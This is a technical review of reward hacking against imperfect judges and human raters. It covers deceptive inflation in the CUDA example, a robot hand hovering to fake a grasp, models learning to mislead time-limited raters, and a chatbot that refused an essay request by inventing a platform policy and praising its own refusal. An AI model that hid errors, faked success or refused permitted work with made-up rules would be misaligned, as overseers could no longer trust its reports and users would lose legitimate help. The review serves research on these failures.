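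A log that mentions only the driver is now ambiguous. The agent may have stopped after installing the driver (worth 1) or tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure (worth 1 − 6 = −5). The table gives the value of three policies in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs half the time and the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. In the second, CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

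| After installing the driver | J, first case | J_obs, first case | J, second case | J_obs, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case the best policy is to try CUDA openly, but hiding errors looks better. When the installation fails, an evaluator who is 50% suspicious values the silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, while a visible error message brings the total to −4. Training on J_obs therefore selects the agent that hides its errors. The average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5, so this is deceptive inflation. An evaluator at 50% is already fairly wary, but the open attempt would look better only if suspicion passed 5/6, about 83%.

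The evaluator in the second case is that suspicious, and the result is worse. CUDA will almost certainly fail to install, so the agent should stop after installing the driver, but to this evaluator stopping looks like a cover-up. Training therefore selects overjustification, in which the agent openly attempts a nearly hopeless installation, which shows that it is hiding nothing but loses 3.5 points. No other level of suspicion would help. For any chance of success above zero and below one third, a hidden attempt looks better than stopping, because it leaves the same log when it fails and a better one when it works.

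Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the resulting agents behaved as predicted in the table. This result confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often similar situations arise in real training, since the examples are deliberately tiny and the evaluator follows the assumed formula exactly.

### What the evaluator would need to know

Lang and colleagues make mostly generous assumptions about the evaluator. They assume that the evaluator holds a belief over complete histories of the environment, computes an expected value from it and chooses accordingly, with some noise. They acknowledge that people don't do this, and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. They also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes cases where the agent tells the evaluator that everything went well.

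The most important assumption is that the evaluator's belief doesn't depend on the policy being judged. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the exact policy, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly from both. Such an evaluator could score the policy correctly on average without a recording. No real evaluator meets these conditions, but the result helps explain why training causes trouble. What a recording implies depends on which policy produced it. A frozen judge gives the same score to a picture of a cup apparently on the shelf whichever robot produced it, though the picture may be good evidence of success from a robot that has never learned to fake one and poor evidence from a robot that has trained on such pictures for a week.

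Another solution is to model the evaluator's beliefs and allow for them when learning the reward. This works if the feedback, interpreted correctly, leaves only one candidate for G (up to a constant). The feedback in the CUDA example doesn't, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The comparisons determine only an average value for the two cases, so a reward that strongly favours switching off the messages fits the evidence as well as the true one. In a companion example, the agent installs Python and then its package NumPy, which by default produces no message when installed successfully. An ordinary RLHF agent never attempts to install NumPy if the evaluator is trusting, because the evaluator already takes the absence of a message as a sign of success. If the evaluator is distrustful, the agent switches on a long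 log that the evaluator would rather not read. The feedback in this example does determine G, and modelling the beliefs led to the right policy with both evaluators. It also did so in one of two CUDA cases, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

The method needs the belief function B as an input. Small errors in B cause only small errors in the learned reward, provided the feedback would otherwise have determined G. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that this guarantee fails for larger errors, when the assumed model of the evaluator doesn't cover the evaluator's real beliefs. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks. It is also unclear who would specify B for a vision-language model evaluating video of a kitchen.

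Sometimes no way of scoring the recordings works. Lang and colleagues construct such a case, which can be adapted to the cup. Suppose that a robot trying to shelve the cup visibly drops it one time in twenty, and that leaving the cup at a misleading spot on the worktop always produces the same picture as a shelved cup. A judge gives the score A to that picture and F to the picture of a dropped cup. Honest shelving earns 0.95A + 0.05F on average, while leaving the cup at the misleading spot earns A. The robot therefore scores highest by using the misleading spot if A is higher than F, and by dropping the cup on purpose if F is higher. The robot needs another camera or a sensor on the shelf, because a better model looking at the same picture still couldn't tell a shelved cup from a misplaced one. More generally, Lang and colleagues suggest combining easily obtained partial views with some full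 views that take more effort to get, or finding a way to question the agent about what the evaluator can't see.

### Correcting for a judge's errors, before and after training

If a judge's errors are known, it may seem enough to subtract them. Take a robot that shelves the cup in 10% of attempts and a judge that accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures. Out of 1,000 episodes, the judge accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 180 of the 900 failures. Measured success is 27.5%, and only about 35% of the accepted episodes are real. The correction used earlier for the finished policy has the general form

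$$\text{true success} = \frac{\text{measured} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failures that it accepts. Here it gives (0.275 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.10, which is right.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to correct estimates from imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that an uncorrected judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. The judge above switches from overrating to underrating at a true success rate of 80%.

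The corrected figure can be less precise than one based on human labels alone. With 100 hand-labelled successes and 100 hand-labelled failures to estimate the judge's error rates, and unlimited judged episodes, their variance formula gives 10% plus or minus about 9 points. Labelling 200 random episodes from the robot and ignoring the judge gives plus or minus 4 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also found that human labels alone were more precise for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. On an easier benchmark, one judge did beat human labels alone.

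The correction therefore saves work mainly when the same labels can be reused for many policies, which requires TPR and FPR to stay the same across policies. The success rate can change. If a robot improved to a true success rate of 58% while failing in the same ways as before, its measured success would be 63.5%, and the formula would return 58%.

Training an agent on the judge's verdicts can change how the agent fails, because it rewards failures that the judge accepts. Suppose the true success rate stays at 10%, but the failures shift towards those that the judge mistakes for successes, until it accepts 60% of all failures.

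| | Before training | Real improvement | Failures that fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 10% | 58% | 10% |
| Failures accepted | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Measured success | 27.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Corrected with the original error rates | 10% | 58% | 58% |
| Accepted episodes that are real | 35% | 87% | 15% |

The last two columns have the same measured success and the same corrected success, so nothing in the judge's acceptance rate distinguishes a robot that has learned the task from one that has learned nothing useful. Writing t for true success and FPR′ for the new false-positive rate, the corrected figure is too high by

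$$(1 - t)\,\frac{\text{FPR}' - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = 0.9 \times \frac{0.40}{0.75} = 0.48$$

Dividing by TPR − FPR makes the error larger when the judge is weaker. Error rates measured before training describe how the judge handles the old policy's failures, so correcting the new policy's score requires measuring them again on the new policy's episodes. With the new FPR of 60%, the formula gives (0.635 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.10 again. The new labels must also come from something better than the same recording, because people labelling from it may make the same mistakes as the judge.

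The 60% figure is an illustration, and experiments would have to measure how far real training shifts the failures. But error rates can differ enough to ruin the correction even when nobody has trained against the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (TPR − FPR was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen), and the correction magnified the resulting gap in scores. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each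 model before using one set for all of them.

### Which judges are hackable

If TPR and FPR really were the same for every policy, training on the judge would be safe in one important respect. Perceived success would be

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\, J(\pi)$$

which rises whenever true success rises. By the definition from Skalse and colleagues given earlier, a judge is hackable only if some switch of policy raises J_obs and lowers J. A straight upward line rules that out. So a judge that accepts 20% of failures purely at random isn't hackable, even though about two thirds of the episodes it accepts from the weak robot are failures. It makes learning slower and noisier, but it doesn't reward the wrong thing.

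A judge becomes hackable when it accepts some kinds of failure more readily than others. Suppose one policy shelves the cup 10% of the time and otherwise drops it in plain view. If the judge accepts 95% of real successes and never accepts a visible drop, this policy's perceived success is 9.5%. A second policy always leaves the cup at the misleading spot, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, so its perceived success is 60% even though its true success is zero. The same can happen with any two kinds of failure that have different acceptance rates, if the robot can produce either at will and can mix in a few real successes. A camera judge almost certainly has such a pair, because some failures are easier to see than others. High accuracy on a test set doesn't rule this out.

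Limiting the robot to policies that the judge already rates as nearly perfect doesn't help in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that their result for policies that may act at random still holds under this limit, and also among policies that act almost without randomness. They also prove that some imperfect but unhackable reward exists for any finite list of policies, but this doesn't establish whether a particular judge's reward is unhackable.

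Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, partly because it counts a pair as hackable when an excellent behaviour scores badly as well as when a worthless one scores well. Training on the score is much less likely to find the excellent behaviour than the worthless one. The definition also doesn't measure how much true success training could lose, or how quickly.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a correlated proxy, as defined earlier, is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy.

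The robot whose perceived success rose from 27.5% to 63.5% meets neither definition, because its true success stayed at 10% rather than falling. It does show deceptive inflation relative to its starting policy, because failures that the judge accepted as successes rose from 18% to 54% of all episodes. This may be the more useful warning for anyone who trains on a judge, since a whole run can improve only appearances without making the robot any worse. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to obtain a policy under controlled conditions, then validating that policy before deploying it.

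## Human raters and text judges that were exploited

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's opinions of short video clips as the only reward. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were holding the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the case, which is probably the best-known example of deceptive inflation.

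*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method, an early form of RLHF. A rater watches two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. In tests on walking robots and Atari games, contractors took three to five seconds per pair. The reward model's predictions follow the same logistic rule that Lang and colleagues assume. If it gives two clips total rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first is about 73%. Raters judge clips of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training, but they see less than 1% of what it does, and the reward model scores the rest.

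The hand exploited the same lack of depth that makes a cup in front of a cupboard look like it is inside. A hand floating well in front of a ball can cover the same pixels as a hand closed around it. A hand at half the distance looks twice as large, but in a bare simulated scene a rater has little to compare it with. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

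This case shows that training can find such a behaviour without anyone planting it, but not how often that happens. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs, how many ratings were wrong, or the rate of real grasps before or after the fix. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour and attributes the behaviour to the single camera angle. That explanation fits the fix, but neither account includes a run with a second camera. Researchers also tend to share failures that make good stories, so a collection of them is a poor guide to how common such failures are.

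In this method, the score can be wrong because the rater misjudges a clip or because the reward model mispredicts the rater. The grasping hand looks like a rater's mistake, since changing what raters saw fixed it. Christiano and colleagues found a clear example of a reward model's mistake in Pong. The labels there came from the game's true score, so no rater could have misjudged a clip. But the researchers collected labels only at the start of training, so the reward model was trained only on beginners' play. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

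### Raters with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters' mistakes in a controlled experiment. They gave 35 people three minutes to check each of a language model's answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students ten minutes to check each program. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. To compare the same questions, the study counted accepted wrong answers only where the model was wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed the models' real accuracy, but raters accepted more wrong answers afterwards. On the passages, the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65%, or from 47% to 70% with a different reward model. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points.

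A 2026 review of the study's code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. The reviewers corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. If they are right, the study's figures show how much a faulty training setup can shift human raters' false positives, which defeats a correction based on old error rates, but they don't estimate the shift in well-run training.

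### The rise and fall of the true score

Collecting enough human labels to follow this process in detail costs too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human rater with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It scored 100,000 pairs of written answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the result.

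They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the policy stays the same but writes n answers, and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. The KL divergence from the starting policy measures how far either method has gone. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

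Here α mainly sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Each method has its own values, which depend on the proxy. The table uses illustrative ones for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
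| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. Beyond 147 answers, adding more makes the pick worse. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and falls back to zero by d = 12.2. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergences are not directly comparable between the two methods.

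Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z, where both are normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x̂ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Similarly, a judge that accepts failures purely at random slows learning without rewarding the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues think that when the gold score does fall, it is mainly because the answers are unlike those the proxy was trained on, and its scores for them are less related to quality.

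One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked a confused answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Given 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The trend is clear only when averaged over many questions, but the gold model is also a judge and may have been wrong to prefer the pothole answer.

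Larger proxies and more labels both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters was no better at exploiting the proxy than one with 1.2 billion. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, only these two sizes were compared, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a judge.

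A common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which reduces a policy's reward for moving away from its starting behaviour. In these experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Fresh labels look more promising in theory. If training covers the same distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. Four stages would add about 2.5 to the gain of 1.8 in the example above. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The prediction is consistent with the failure in Pong, where all the labels were collected at the start of training.

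The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on preferences between summaries and used GPT-4 as the outside judge (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Policies with more freedom to move away from their starting point did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse.

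Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of labelled data affects the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one by treating the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain Δ can't exceed

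$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. A policy that stays too close to its starting point can't use everything in the labels. Once K is well above ln(pM), the labels have nothing more to offer, and further optimisation risks following the proxy's errors.

The rule was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which were used to choose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √ln M, far more closely than with M or √M, although ln M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Extra labels therefore add little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. The rule gives the height of the peak but not the shape of the decline after it. The test also involved no human labels or policy training,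 only choosing among existing answers or reweighting them.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

These experiments count whatever the gold judge prefers as correct. Gao and colleagues therefore cite the grasping hand as an error their setup can't detect. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), but also read the answers.

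Liu and colleagues' gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The team then used these judges to train three small chatbots.

The chatbots trained on judges without reasoning mostly earned top marks from those judges, but their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so these runs succeeded by that measure.

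One chatbot, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse requests. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a policy that banned the request. The gold judge gave this answer a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of the chatbot's answers and found the same strategy throughout. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't help.

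The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model. The chatbot scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The other two chatbots did less well on this benchmark. All the judges here are older models, so the result doesn't show that the trick would fool the best models of late 2026.

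The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When trained without that reasoning, they led to the usual collapse. A plausible explanation is that copying the reasoning also copied the gold judge's blind spots, so an answer that fooled the smaller judge fooled the gold judge too. Agreement with the gold judge's scores, the usual measure of a judge's quality, did little to predict the collapse. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, and training on it led to high gold scores. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but with a list of criteria for each question, scored 89.7, yet training on it led to a collapse.

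### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of specific, weighted criteria for judging an answer. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and when every weight is positive, the reward is the weight of the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the total weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a chatbot this way on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

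To see what training was adding, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They then measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

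The weak judge disagreed with the panel on only 17% of medical criteria before training, but by the end most of the new credits it gave were wrong. The share of wrong credits may have risen partly because real improvements were running out. But the weak judge's reward also kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the chatbot trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The chatbot trained on the strong judge was still improving at the end.

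The judges wrongly gave credit in three kinds of cases, which were about equally common: the answer met only part of a criterion, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or the answer made a related point instead of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both and barely changed during training.

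Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the chatbot write answers using the rubric, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This measure closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward did not indicate when to stop training.

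Using a strong judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When a panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the chatbot trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained chatbot gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something. Only 9% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content.

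In the medical runs, the stronger judge cut the loss in overall quality by more than half. The link between the rubrics' imbalance and the longer, less accurate answers is only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once, and they acknowledge that the panel may share weaknesses with the judges it checks. The invented policies that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 show that it could.

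### From text to video

Text judges' agreement scores were a poor guide to how well the judges would work in training, and a video judge's accuracy on recorded episodes is probably no better. A second video model is a weak check on the first if both learned from similar data, and a weaker one if both also use footage from the same camera.

The problem of incomplete rubrics should carry over to video judges too. RoboReward's rubric scores only the final state, so a judge that applied it more accurately would still ignore a glass broken on the way to the cupboard.

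However, a stronger judge may help less with video than with text. A text judge sees the whole answer, so most of its mistakes come from misreading or missing knowledge, and a better model makes fewer of them. A video may not show the evidence the judge needs, and the white lines worked because they added it.

The fitted curves are also unlikely to transfer unchanged. The text policies all started as working language models, so a large KL divergence meant they had moved far from mostly sensible behaviour. A robot that starts with random movements has no useful behaviour to preserve by staying close to its starting policy, and it must move far from that policy to learn anything.

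Robots also have fewer ways to influence a judge. A chatbot can write anything, including praise for its own answer, while a robot arm can show the camera only what it can physically do. An agent that operates a computer is closer to the chatbot, because it can put text on the screen that the judge will read.

An agent can exploit a judge's error only after coming across it by chance during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers give a rubric judge known biases and test whether training exploits them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, reports that in experiments of this kind training exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. By that logic, the hovering-hand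 trick should be easy to find, because a hand that reaches for a ball will often pass in front of it by chance.

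## Tests of judges on recorded robot and game episodes

Researchers can also test a judge without training anything on its scores. They collect finished episodes, establish which ones succeeded, and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. The labels come from people who watch the recordings or, in a game or simulator, from code that reads the state. Counting the verdicts gives a *confusion matrix*:

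| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Real failure | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three common measures come from these counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of accepted episodes that are real successes. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. It ignores correct rejections, so how to interpret a score depends on the share of episodes that are successes. A judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 67% if half the episodes are successes, but 18% if only a tenth are.

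### Two tests of MineCLIP

MineCLIP, the Minecraft judge that scores how well a clip fits an instruction, did almost perfectly on its first test. Fan and colleagues chose four tasks that had no success check in code: finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. For each task, people put together 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. MineCLIP gives a score at every step, so the researchers averaged the scores over each episode, sorted the 200 averages into two clusters, and put the cut-off halfway between the cluster centres. F1 ranged from 97.4% to 100%, which means about five errors in 200 at worst.

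The test seems to have been easy, though. The version of MineCLIP that ignores the order of frames did at least as well on every task as the version that uses it, so recognising the scene was apparently enough. CLIP, the general image model MineCLIP builds on, scored 98.4% on finding an ocean without any Minecraft training, which Fan and colleagues think is because the game's oceans look like real ones. On finding a portal, CLIP scored 48.7%, less than it would have got by accepting every episode. The cut-off also relied on each batch containing both successes and failures, because the clustering method splits any batch in two and would have passed some episodes even in a batch of 200 failures.

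Fan and colleagues then tried five harder tasks, with 50 labelled YouTube clips for each. The order-sensitive version scored 95.9% on riding a minecart but only 63.7% on building a house, where the other version scored 37.4%. If half the house clips were successes, a judge that accepted every clip would have beaten both versions. A single picture can show that someone is riding a minecart, but a house under construction can look much like a finished one.

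Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, asked a different question: which of two attempts at the same task is better? They collected 500 episodes of 60 Minecraft tasks from agents and human players. Twenty expert players compared pairs of attempts, and the researchers kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner, dropping ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad. These are the F1 scores for picking the same winner as the experts:

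| Judge | Survive | Build | Craft | Mine | Explore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| JarvisVLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

The last three are vision-language models that receive every 30th frame. GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task, and the judge then grades the episode on six qualities, including task progress, efficiency and creativity. GPT-4o did worst on crafting, where success can depend on small details in a menu.

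MineCLIP's zero for exploring is odd, because two of the four tasks it had handled almost perfectly involved finding things. Random guessing would give an F1 of around 50% if each answer were right equally often. A zero could mean that MineCLIP consistently preferred the worse attempt or that it always gave the same answer, and F1 can't distinguish these. The two tests measure different abilities, so MineCLIP's accuracy didn't fall from 98% to 35% on the same problem. A score can separate an ocean from a field and still be useless for ranking two walks to the ocean. Training also depends on telling a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one.

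The 91.5% agreement with people that Zheng and colleagues report for GPT-4o is the average F1 over the six qualities. Task progress, the quality closest to success, has the lowest score (84%), and creativity has the highest (100%). Those scores come from comparing pairs of episodes. When people and GPT-4o graded single episodes instead, their grades for creativity had the weakest correlation of the six, 0.63, compared with 0.78 for progress. The correlations between two people grading the same episode were 0.69 for creativity and 0.83 for progress, so GPT-4o came fairly close to a second human rater.

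### Sixty videos and six annotators

The newest of these tests, from October 2026, covers many more kinds of game. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PlaySuite, a collection of 5,734 small independent games. The games have no common scoring system, so the judge looks for visible events, and a fixed rule converts these into a level from 0 to 4. A victory screen earns a 4, whatever else happened. Completing an objective earns a 3, and so does both reaching a new area and raising the score. Doing only one of those last two earns a 2, and visible control of the game earns a 1.

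Six people graded 60 videos without knowing which of 14 models had played. Varghese and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's α:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the squared distance between the two grades, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. The six people had an α of 0.624, well below the 1 that would mean perfect agreement. Adding the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, as a seventh rater lowered α to 0.605.

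That small drop understates how much the judge differs from a person, because only six of the 21 pairs among the seven raters include the judge. If D_e stayed about the same, the judge's agreement with people was roughly 0.56.

The researchers also compared four judges on the same videos:

| Judge | Agreement with people on events | Grade within one level of a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.4% | 90.4% |
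| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.9% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 77.9% | 81.2% |

The Qwen judges came within one level almost as often as two people did with each other (93.0% of comparisons), but this is easy to achieve because most runs in the benchmark made little or no progress. By the benchmark's own scores, models playing without a record of their earlier moves reached level 2 or higher in only about 14% of runs on the larger group of games. A judge that ignored the video and always answered 1 would have been within one level in at least 86% of those runs. If the 60 videos were similar, it would have done better on this measure than two of the four judges tested.

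Gemma's results also show how a fixed rule can magnify errors. Gemma recognised events nearly as well as the Qwen models, but its grades were much further from people's, probably because some events affect the grade far more than others. Reporting one victory screen that never appeared raises a run's grade from 0 to 4, while an error about a menu doesn't change it. All four judges are open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the test doesn't establish how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

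### When a judge scores its own pupil

Comparing two judges requires a measure independent of both, which an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) lacked. The researchers had found that MineCLIP gives similar high scores whenever the target is in view, so an agent gets little credit for walking towards it. Their alternative, CLIP4MC, has the same architecture but is trained differently. When the target fills less than 2% of the picture, the training procedure sometimes presents a matching clip and sentence as a mismatch. The smaller the target looks, the more often this happens, up to half the time. As a result, the score tends to rise as the agent gets closer.

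Jiang and colleagues trained two agents to dig a hole, one on MineCLIP's score and the other on CLIP4MC's. They had no way to check whether an agent had succeeded, so they ran each one for 100 episodes and scored both with MineCLIP. The agent trained on MineCLIP got the higher average, which the researchers say was expected because it had been trained to raise that score. It would probably have scored higher even if the other agent had dug better holes. The CLIP4MC agent still scored well above an agent acting at random, which shows that it learned something relevant.

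In four hunting tasks, the game's code could detect whether the animal had been killed. The success rates there favour CLIP4MC:

| Judge used in training | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP, as released | 11.6% | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| MineCLIP, retrained on cleaner data | 17.3% | 33.0% | 14.1% | 15.3% |
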